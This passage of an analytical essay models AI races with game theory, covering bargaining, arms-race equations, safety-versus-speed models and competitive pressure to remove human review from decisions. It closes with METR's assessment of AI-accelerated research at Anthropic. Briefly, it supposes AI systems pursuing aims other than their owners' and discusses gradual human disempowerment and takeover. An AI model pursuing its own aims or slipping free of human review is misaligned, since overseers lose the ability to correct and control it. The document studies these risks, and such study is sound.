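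| Principle | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 5 | 5 |
| Equal gains over the fallbacks | 6 | 4 |
| Shares in proportion to the fallbacks | 6.7 | 3.3 |

Birch can argue that partners in a joint enterprise should share its product equally. Alder can reply that it would gain 1 from an equal split while Birch would gain 3. Neither is mistaken, and more information about AI risk would not resolve the dispute. The United States and China could have a similar dispute over computing power, since a freeze at present levels would preserve the American advantage and equal ceilings would remove it.

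If Alder insists on equal gains and Birch on equal division, the talks fail and each gets its fallback. Suppose that when both are willing to give way, they settle halfway between the two proposals.

| Bargaining | Birch gives way | Birch insists |
|---|---|---|
| Alder gives way | 5.5, 4.5 | 5, 5 |
| Alder insists | 6, 4 | 4, 2 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the game of chicken. Each company does best if it insists and the other gives way, and worst if both insist. A precedent, a mediator whom both respect or a payment from one side to the other could settle the matter. Repeated dealings alone can't, because patient companies could sustain any of these divisions. People often reach agreements without a principle that everyone accepts, so the objection doesn't prove that talks will fail. But talks take time, and the companies can keep racing in the meantime.

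The principle they choose can even encourage a rival to improve its fallback during the talks. If Alder raises its fallback from 4 to 5, equal gains would entitle it to 6.5 instead of 6, and Birch's share would fall to 3.5. Under equal division, a better fallback would not increase Alder's share, but if Alder's fallback rises above 5, it will refuse an equal share even though both could still gain from an agreement.

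## How hard a race pushes its contestants

Rivals who have not agreed to hold back may race a little or recklessly. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist who studied the arms races before the two world wars, worked out one way to tell which to expect. Let *x* and *y* be what two countries spend on arms. Each country spends more in response to the other's spending, while the cost of its own arms holds it back:

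d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's spending changes. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, *a* and *b* measure how strongly cost restrains each country, and *g* and *h* stand for motives unrelated to the other's arms, such as an old grievance.

Suppose both countries start with zero spending, a cost coefficient of 2 and a grievance of 10. If each has a reaction coefficient of 1, spending settles at 10, where the three terms cancel out (10 − 20 + 10 = 0). If each has a reaction coefficient of 3, spending rises without limit.

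| Time | Spending with reaction 1 | Spending with reaction 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

In general, spending settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Because *k* and *l* are multiplied, one calm country can stop the escalation. If one country reacts with a strength of 3 and the other with 1, *kl* is 3 and *ab* is 4, so spending settles at 50 and 30.

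Cost may restrain AI developers less than it restrained governments buying battleships, because AI also earns money. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) claims that nobody meaningfully regulates the race among companies or the race between the two superpowers, leaving only financial and physical constraints. Investors can even punish restraint. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin notes that AI stocks fell after company leaders called in September 2026 for a slowdown.

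Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why people who do think may still end up in an arms race. In what he called the security dilemma, a country that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbour, which then arms too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that this happens especially when nobody can distinguish offensive capabilities from defensive ones. That is often the case with AI. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or attack someone else, and a rival can't tell from the system alone which use the owner intends.

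### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which haste itself could destroy everyone, a kind of race that neither Richardson nor Jervis was describing. Much later work starts from this model.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

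A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. μ represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

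The cut would improve the team's chance of winning. Whatever its best rival's capability is, there is a chance of about ε/μ that the team's own capability is lower by less than ε, in which case the cut makes the team win instead of lose. The AI works with probability *s* whoever builds it, so winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.

The cut hurts the team if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. In that case, its AI is ε less likely to work, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

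In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal, because otherwise the team would want to change its safety level:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*).

Safety can't exceed 1, so the full result is *s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), which matches the formula in the paper.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. In the two-team case, each team wins half the time and has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one team cut its safety to 0.4, it would win 59.5% of the time, but its expected utility would fall to 0.238. If it raised its safety to 0.6, it would win 40.5% of the time and its expected utility would be 0.243. Neither team gains by making either change alone, although each would have an expected utility of 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

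Lower enmity considerably raises the level of safety that teams choose. With *e* = 0.4, the formula gives 1.25 for two teams, so both choose complete safety. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5.

### When the teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete safety if that is above 1. A weak team therefore chooses a low level of safety, and if all the teams are weak, the winner will be one that did so.

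If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). These values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is therefore the highest safety level at which the leader can be sure of keeping its lead. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

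The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |

A close contest can therefore make an agreement to share power more attractive, but as long as there is no agreement, the leader can take very few safety precautions without risking its lead.

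### Fear of being ruled by the winner

In this model, a team has high enmity if it expects a rival's win to leave it much worse off, whether or not it hates the rival. Enmity rises if losing the race means being ruled by the winner, so fear of concentrated power can itself speed up the race. This effect is an inference from the model, and Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss it.

Suppose the heads of two AI companies expect the loser to remain rich and influential, so each values losing at 0.6. Enmity is then 0.4, and with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, both companies choose complete safety. If they then become convinced that the winner will control the government and everyone else, and each values losing at only 0.1, enmity rises to 0.9. Safety falls to 0.56 and the probability of disaster rises from zero to 44%, although neither company's technology has changed.

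*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on developers' commitments to share enormous profits, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this model. The formula averages the value of winning and the value of losing, then multiplies the result by the expected level of safety. In the example, the payoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.31. The drop to 0.55 would have happened even if both companies had remained completely safe, because defeat is now worse; the rest comes from racing.

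In the same figures, an agreement on complete safety would bring the companies no gain when enmity is 0.4, but at 0.9 it would raise each company's payoff from 0.31 to 0.55. Fear of domination makes racing more tempting but also makes an enforceable agreement more valuable, so its net effect depends on whether such an agreement is available.

A model of two states by Roussel and colleagues gives the inference some support. It includes a "winner's advantage" that is larger when the loser faces subordination. Suppose two equal states regard a catastrophe as twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the model's formulas imply that each state should pause when it is at least 42% sure the other will. If the loser keeps nothing, each state must be at least 79% sure.

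We don't know how much enmity real leaders have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI among the main challenges ahead, so a leader who feared it would not be eccentric. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such officials would have high enmity. The model's paper considers enmity only up to *e* = 1, but its algebra also works for higher values, which describe people who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. At *e* = 2, two teams would choose a safety level of only 0.25.

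Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Credible limits on what any winner could do to the losers should also lower it. A public warning that the winner will rule everyone could raise enmity if it includes no proposal for preventing that outcome.

### How later models change the results

The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how large the effects of racing could be. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each may devote to research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%.

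Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose other values to fit them, so these figures are not forecasts. The large benefit of delay also depends on his assumption that safety knowledge accumulates over time and that, at the usual rate of safety research, half of it accumulates without any dedicated computing power. Slowing down would help less if people learned less during the extra months.

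More usefully, he separates two reasons for racing: companies compete for a prize, and each ignores much of the danger that its speed creates for the others. When full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the competition first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. When the chance is 25%, it eliminates 69%. The competition accounts for less if he removes the other reason first, but on average it still explains 65% of the difference in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case. So telling companies more about the dangers may not slow them much while the prize remains.

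Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors increase the danger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do.) They also find that with enough companies in the market, all of them may race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

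Suppose a company called Alder has rivals that will build a dangerous AI system whether or not it competes. There is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 4, and otherwise the winner gains 1. Even a company sure to win the race expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But a company that stays out expects −0.3 × 4 = −1.2, so Alder competes.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further and concludes that contestants will race however large the catastrophe is, because they suffer the same harm whoever moves first, so it doesn't affect their choice. That conclusion is plausible only if a contestant's own restraint barely affects the danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that convincingly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one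 company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. We can relax this by making a team's score *c* − *ds*, where *d* is the speed lost per unit of safety. Cutting safety by ε then improves the score by *d*ε, and the same derivation gives *s* = μ/(*ned*). With five teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if *d* falls from 1 to 0.5, and becomes complete if *d* is 0.2 or less. Training AI to follow instructions reliably may have a low *d* because customers also want it, while months of testing before a launch probably have a high *d*. A race could therefore leave some precautions intact while eliminating others.

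In older models of research races that Fudenberg and Koh cite, a firm that falls far behind can become discouraged and give up. Something similar happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public, because a leader whose lead is at least *e* can be completely safe. But a laggard may also gamble. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often than those who were ahead, and an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%.

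This is the kind of reaction that Richardson's *k* and *l* represent, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. The researchers set out to test whether the level of risk and people's attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found no support for either hypothesis. They found the effect of falling behind later, in exploratory analyses. Also, unlike in an AI catastrophe, the risk a player accumulated in the game threatened only that player.

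Third, a company may stay behind on purpose. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of moving first can cause premature launches, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

**Uncertainty about rivals.** Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safer when teams don't know one another's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The difference comes mostly from whether contestants can respond to one another. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can retaliate once they discover cheating. When the danger is moderate, they can sustain restraint only if they discover one another's progress quickly enough. When the danger is high, they can sustain it however long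 discovery takes. Since real developers make many decisions over several years, openness about capabilities is probably more helpful than Armstrong's model implies.

Uncertainty about the technology has a more consistent effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it makes cutting corners less likely to secure victory. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, a mutual pause becomes stable when the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 0.8 times.

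**Trust between states.** Each state needs 79% confidence in the other side when a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, but only 31% when it is four times as bad. Agreement on the danger can therefore partly replace trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. A government that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed will therefore overestimate what it gains by speeding up.

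### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state or company as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians also compete within their own countries, and that an American president's party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. A leader who fears being imprisoned by a foreign victor may also have much higher enmity than the country's citizens.

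The models also tend to end the race once one contestant wins, but a loser might keep developing its own system, which would prolong the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states must either pause or race, although a government could also continue development with stricter precautions. Abraham and colleagues object that *Racing to the Precipice* does not explain why contestants invest in the race. It models how many precautions teams will skip once they are competing, but the answer to an arms race may be to make the prize less attractive.

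Nobody has measured enmity or how much a given precaution slows a contestant down. We can use the models to work out which changes should make a race more dangerous, but not how dangerous the present one is.

### How to recognise a race

Rapid progress doesn't prove that there is a race in the sense used here, because companies may hurry to please customers or investors without giving up safety or control. Even if others are racing, that doesn't prove that joining them is worthwhile. A post by the research group AI Impacts compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether these contain treasure or enemy soldiers, in which case the other cities' hurry is a poor reason to want the biggest horse.

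An assessor should look for precautions that change in response to rivals. If Alder normally tests a model for six weeks but tests for only three when Birch has just launched a better one, that is good evidence of a race. If Alder always tests for three weeks, it may simply be careless or impatient. In Richardson's terms, the assessor has to separate a contestant's reaction to its rival from motives it would have anyway. Launches close together are weaker evidence, because new chips may have reached every company at the same time.

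How a contestant responds when its rivals slow down can also indicate why it is racing. One that was racing only to avoid falling behind should slow down too, while one that speeds up probably wants to dominate. Martin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. This fits a race driven by fear of falling behind, though what companies say is weak evidence of their motives.

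The evidence about behaviour is mostly indirect. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, which shows haste but not a loss of safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions safety researchers who resigned from leading companies in 2024, saying that launch schedules were taking precedence over safety procedures. Their complaint bears more directly on safety, but it comes only from people who left. Better evidence would be each company's records of how long it tested its models, who could delay a launch and how often managers overruled them, compared with the dates of its rivals' launches.

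## When rivalry makes each actor hand decisions to AI

When a company shortens its safety tests to keep up with a rival, people still decide whether to launch. Rivalry can also lead the company to leave such decisions to AI, and the temptation grows as AI gets faster at the rest of the work.

Suppose that staff at two companies, Alder and Birch, spend twelve weeks preparing each large training run and three weeks reviewing it. Skipping the review would shorten the cycle from fifteen weeks to twelve and allow 25% more runs, which cautious executives might not think worth the risk. If AI takes over the preparation and finishes it in one week, the cycle falls to four weeks, and skipping the review would allow four times as many runs. The staff review takes as long as before, but it now makes up three quarters of the cycle.

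Competition can then remove people from a decision in four steps:

1. AI becomes able to make the decision about as well as people do, and much faster or more cheaply.
2. One competitor hands the decision over and gains customers, territory or time.
3. Its rivals hand over the same decision to win back what they have lost.
4. The people who check the AI's decisions become the slowest part of the process, so each competitor checks fewer of them.

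Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why someone would delegate decisions to AI before any rival does. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social contributions for staff, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. These reasons would apply to a monopoly too. Rivalry matters once someone has delegated, because the others then lose by waiting.

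Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would make delegation hard to reverse. If Alder stops training reviewers because it expects to need none in two years, it may have no competent reviewers to bring back when its AI makes a serious mistake.

Even a law that required human review might achieve little. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi asks what good review does if the reviewers don't understand what is happening and expect to lose their jobs for arguing with the AI or slowing it down. He also stresses that people could lose control in this way even if AI doesn't rebel, collude or misunderstand its instructions.

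### A model of two rivals

A small model shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose Alder and Birch compete for customers worth 10. If both use the same methods, each wins 5. If only one delegates its decisions to AI, it wins 8 and the other wins 2. But a company that delegates loses a fraction *m* of what it wins, because its AI makes errors or pursues aims other than the company's. Each cell gives Alder's payoff and then Birch's.

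| | Birch keeps people in charge | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps people in charge | 5, 5 | 2, 8(1 − *m*) |
| Alder delegates | 8(1 − *m*), 2 | 5(1 − *m*), 5(1 − *m*) |

If Birch keeps people in charge, Alder gains by delegating when 8(1 − *m*) is more than 5, that is, when *m* is below 0.375. If Birch delegates, Alder gains by delegating too when 5(1 − *m*) is more than 2, that is, when *m* is below 0.6.

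| Loss *m* | Neither delegates | Only delegator | Only one to refuse | Both delegate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | Both delegate and neither loses |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.4 | 2 | 4 | Both delegate, though both would prefer that neither did |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | Both delegate or neither does |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 | Neither delegates |

For any loss between zero and 0.375, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise from Birch to keep people in charge would only make delegation more profitable for Alder. Between 0.375 and 0.6, they face an assurance game, in which a smaller loss means each company needs more confidence that the other will keep people in charge. Alder needs to be only 33% sure of this when the loss *m* is 0.5, but 83% sure when it is 0.4.

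The companies act on what they believe *m* to be. If both think it is 0.2 and it is really 0.5, both will delegate expecting to earn 4 but get 2.5. They may not find out for years, because a bad decision about security or hiring can take that long to cause visible harm. They may also ignore losses that fall on other people. If delegation destroys 70% of what a company wins but outsiders bear half of that loss, the company will behave as though *m* were 0.35.

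The limits also depend on how much better AI is than the people it replaces. Suppose a company that delegates alone wins *w* of the 10. Alder will delegate first if *m* is below 1 − 5/*w*, and will follow Birch if *m* is below (*w* − 5)/5.

| What the only delegator wins | Highest loss at which a company delegates first | Highest loss at which it follows a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 20% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 60% |
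| 9 | 44% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | Any loss short of everything |

The bottom row corresponds to the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that strict human oversight could make a company uncompetitive. Such a company would follow a rival in delegating decisions to AI, almost regardless of the loss. But neither company would want to delegate first if the loss were above 50%, so better AI also widens the range of losses in which assurance that the other won't delegate could prevent both from doing so.

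Lost skills have a similar effect. Suppose a company's rival delegates to AI. While the company's staff still have their skills, it would win 2 by keeping them in charge, so it would refuse to delegate at any loss above 60%. Once it has delegated and stopped training them, putting them back in charge would win it only 1, so it would keep delegating at any loss below 80%.

### Why small losses are hard to resist

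Suppose that a company permanently loses 10% of its remaining control over its own decisions in each round of delegation. After ten rounds it has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the control it started with. Alder and Birch would both refuse a 65% loss in one step, because it is above 60%, but they accept ten successive losses of 10% because each is well below 37.5%.

The result depends on the losses being permanent. A company that loses 10% of its revenue each year to its AI's errors has lost 10% of its total revenue over ten years, and may accept that in exchange for faster decisions. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the people in charge could still take a decision back, as well as how often the AI gets it wrong.

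Repeated dealings might help, as Tom Davidson expects. With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation keeps people in charge only if the discount factor is at least (3 − 8*m*)/(3 − 3*m*).

| Loss *m* in each round | Discount factor needed to keep people in charge |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |

The companies must be more patient when the loss is smaller, because the threat is that both will delegate from then on, and this barely hurts when *m* is small. So small losses, which can add up, are the hardest to prevent. If the companies foresee that the losses will accumulate, the threat is stronger and cooperation is easier. But each company must also be able to see whether the other has delegated, which may be difficult when a manager still signs every decision.

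### When many actors delegate

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a prisoner's dilemma among individual users. It may make sense for each person to rely on AI without checking its answers, but when most people do so, their shared standards of evidence decline. Hila thinks better communication and institutional norms can prevent this by committing people to checking.

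He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's account of how behaviour spreads when people have different thresholds for joining in. At a party, one person will dance alone, another will join once someone is dancing, and others will wait for a crowd.

Small differences in companies' thresholds for delegating can make similar groups behave very differently. Suppose the first of ten companies will delegate whatever the others do, the second will delegate once one other company has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up delegating. If the second company had waited for two others, only the first would have delegated. An assessor who sees ten companies delegating therefore can't conclude that most of them wanted to. Persuading one early adopter to wait could achieve more than slowing down all the late ones.

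Once most actors have handed decisions to AI, going back can be unattractive even if human decision-making was better. Hila cites the economist Brian Arthur's finding that an inferior technology can become the better choice after mass adoption, because people have learned to use it and other systems work with it. A bank that wanted people to approve its trades again might find that its suppliers, customers and the exchange all expected an answer within a second.

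### When rivalry makes an actor careful

In the model, neither company benefits from what the other's AI wastes. That assumption is reasonable if the AI spends the money on its own aims. But if Alder's AI approves a faulty product, Birch may gain Alder's customers.

Suppose everything a delegator loses goes to its rival. If Alder delegates alone, it keeps 8 − 8*m* and Birch gets 2 + 8*m*. If both delegate, each loses 5*m* to the other and gains the same amount, so each still has 5. Alder now gains by delegating only when *m* is below 0.375, whatever Birch does. At *m* = 0.5, for example, if Birch has delegated, Alder gets 5 by delegating too and 6 by keeping people in charge. Rivalry therefore discourages both companies from delegating at loss rates where each might otherwise have delegated because the other did. The effect should be strongest where customers can recognise a failure and switch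 easily, and weakest where the harm is slow, hidden or common to every supplier.

The prize is also fixed in this model, although AI can create wealth. If delegation by both companies multiplies the total prize by *G*, each receives 5*G*(1 − *m*), and both are better off than before when *G*(1 − *m*) is more than 1. For example, if AI doubles the prize and wastes 30% of it, each company gets 7 instead of 5. Growth doesn't create more room at the top when the competition is for rank or political control, because only one company can lead the industry and only one party can run the government. So the same delegation could make company owners richer while leaving them in a prisoner's dilemma over power.

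Some research suggests that delegation can help a group cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulations of a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Players did best in the long run when they chose an agent with a pre-defined strategy. The tentative explanation is that people make different mistakes when they program an agent than when they choose each move themselves. The review also concludes that inequality could discourage people from using such agents where they would help most. Because everyone in this game wants to avoid the same disaster, the simulations are weak evidence about companies competing for customers.

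A more basic objection to the competitive account is that people will own AI systems and can therefore control them. Zvi attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and calls it obviously false in many cases, because owners will set systems up to act autonomously when that is more efficient. The disagreement is partly about whether owners can use their control without losing too much business. Alder's owner can order the AI to wait for human approval, but may lose most of the market by doing so. In the model, such an owner delegates despite having the legal right to refuse. Cowen's position is much stronger if waiting for approval puts the owner at almost no disadvantage.

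Waiting for human approval is often only a small disadvantage. A company that chooses a new headquarters once every twenty years gains nothing from choosing it in a second. It could let AI prepare the options and leave the choice to its board, although whoever prepares the options has much of the real authority. The argument that competition pushes actors to hand decisions to AI is most convincing for frequent, urgent decisions, such as setting prices, responding to cyberattacks or choosing the next experiment in a research programme.

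### Choosing an agent more aggressive than oneself

A company may delegate to AI because it is faster or cheaper. It can also gain by delegating to an agent whose goals differ from its own. Schelling discussed this possibility in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that would hesitate to carry out a threat can make the threat more believable by conspicuously giving authority to a commander who would not hesitate.

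In 1985, the economist John Vickers applied the idea to companies whose owners appoint managers. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyse what owners who care only about profit should pay their managers to do. When two companies compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager partly for sales, so that the manager produces more than would maximise profit.

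Suppose the price falls by 1 for each unit the two companies sell, and let demand minus cost be 15, meaning that the very first unit would sell for 15 more than it costs to make. If the companies sell *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, each unit earns 15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. A manager who maximises profit sells half of what his rival leaves, so

*q*₁ = (15 − *q*₂)/2.

If both managers do this, each sells 5 units, each unit earns 5, and each company makes 25.

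Now suppose Alder's owner appoints a manager who behaves as though each unit cost 3 less than it does. He sells (18 − *q*₂)/2. Birch's manager knows this and sells less to keep the price from falling too far. Alder then sells 7 units and Birch sells 4, at a profit of 4 per unit, so Alder makes 28 and Birch makes 16. If Birch's owner appoints a similar manager, each company sells 6 units at a profit of 3 per unit and makes only 18.

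| | Birch's manager maximises profit | Birch's manager is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's manager maximises profit | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| Alder's manager is aggressive | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The figure of 3 comes from Fershtman and Judd's solution, where neither owner could gain by making its manager slightly more or less aggressive. If each unit costs 15 to make, an owner can produce this behaviour by basing the manager's pay 80% on profit and 20% on sales.

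Both managers do exactly what their owners pay them to do, so *m* is zero in the earlier model, yet each owner loses 7. Aligned AI would therefore stop agents from wasting what they win, but it would not stop rivals from deliberately choosing agents that are too aggressive. Customers gain in this example because the companies sell 12 units instead of 10 at a lower price, but civilians caught between two aggressive military systems would not benefit.

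Whether an aggressive agent helps its owner depends on how the rival reacts. Fershtman and Judd find the opposite result when companies sell different products and compete on price. If Alder's manager is known to keep prices high, Birch's manager can safely raise his own. Each owner therefore pays its manager to compete less aggressively, and both earn more than they would with managers who maximised profit. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, find the same pattern when a manager's pay also depends on the rival's profit. When products are substitutes, owners make their managers more aggressive against a rival that sets its quantity and less aggressive against one that sets its price.

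By the same reasoning, a government should want an aggressive AI negotiator if its opponent will back down, as in the game of chicken, and a restrained one if its opponent will match whatever it does, as in Richardson's model of an arms race. A government that misjudges its opponent could choose the wrong negotiator and start the escalation it hoped to deter.

These results also require each side to know how the other's agent will behave. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's incentives or learn them through experience. If Birch's manager didn't know that Alder had appointed an aggressive rival, he wouldn't cut back, and Alder would simply produce too much. AI could make such commitments more believable if an outsider could inspect a system and confirm that its owner can't change it. Without such an inspection, a government could announce that an uncompromising AI controls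 its response to an attack and then quietly rewrite the instructions. (Some governments have publicly ruled out giving AI this role for nuclear weapons.)

The incentive to choose aggressive managers also depends on the number of rivals. Fershtman and Judd show that it shrinks towards zero as the number of companies grows, and a monopolist has none. The problem therefore arises in markets with a few large competitors, which is a fair description of frontier AI.

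Owners may not always fall into this dilemma. Fanti, Gori and Sodini show in *Managerial delegation theory revisited* that when managers can bargain over their pay, owners may prefer not to delegate output decisions. An AI system doesn't bargain over its pay, so this reason for restraint might disappear when AI replaces managers, unless the company that supplies the AI bargains instead.

### How much AI companies delegate

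Delegation to AI matters most in AI research, because that research could produce the decisive lead that rivals fear. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own estimate. That estimate doesn't measure how much authority Claude has. Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks while people chose every goal and decided which models to train, or it could lead a much smaller share that included those decisions.

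Better evidence comes from METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that AI's help with the research explained a large part of the speedup.

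Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of tests had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with high uncertainty.

If both central estimates are right, a rough guess is that AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the rate of progress. A company that refused AI's help would then progress at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. After a year, it would be behind by between eight and nine months of progress at the old rate. The lead in this industry has often changed within weeks, which suggests that a company that refused all such help would soon be unable to compete.

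But most of this gain did not require Anthropic to hand over its decisions. Diario Popular reports that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. So there is strong evidence that companies gain from using AI, but little evidence of how much more they would gain by removing people from the remaining decisions. Alder and Birch's model is about that additional gain. It may be small today because AI's judgement is not good enough, but the researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggest this could soon change.

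The estimates are also uncertain. METR's index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Companies' impressions of their own productivity deserve still less weight. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees thought that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast, although the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. Treating one figure as the other would be misleading, since a person may write code much faster and then wait for an experiment to finish. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had recommended that Anthropic improve its internal surveys with different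 framing, larger samples and more finely graded answers.

### Is rivalry the reason?

A company with no competitors would also want to do research twice as fast, so AI's usefulness explains much of what METR found. Some details suggest rivalry plays a part too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company withheld what was driving the acceleration because it was commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down while METR was measuring how much his own company had sped up, which is what we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. But ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company might want to impress investors even if it had no rivals.

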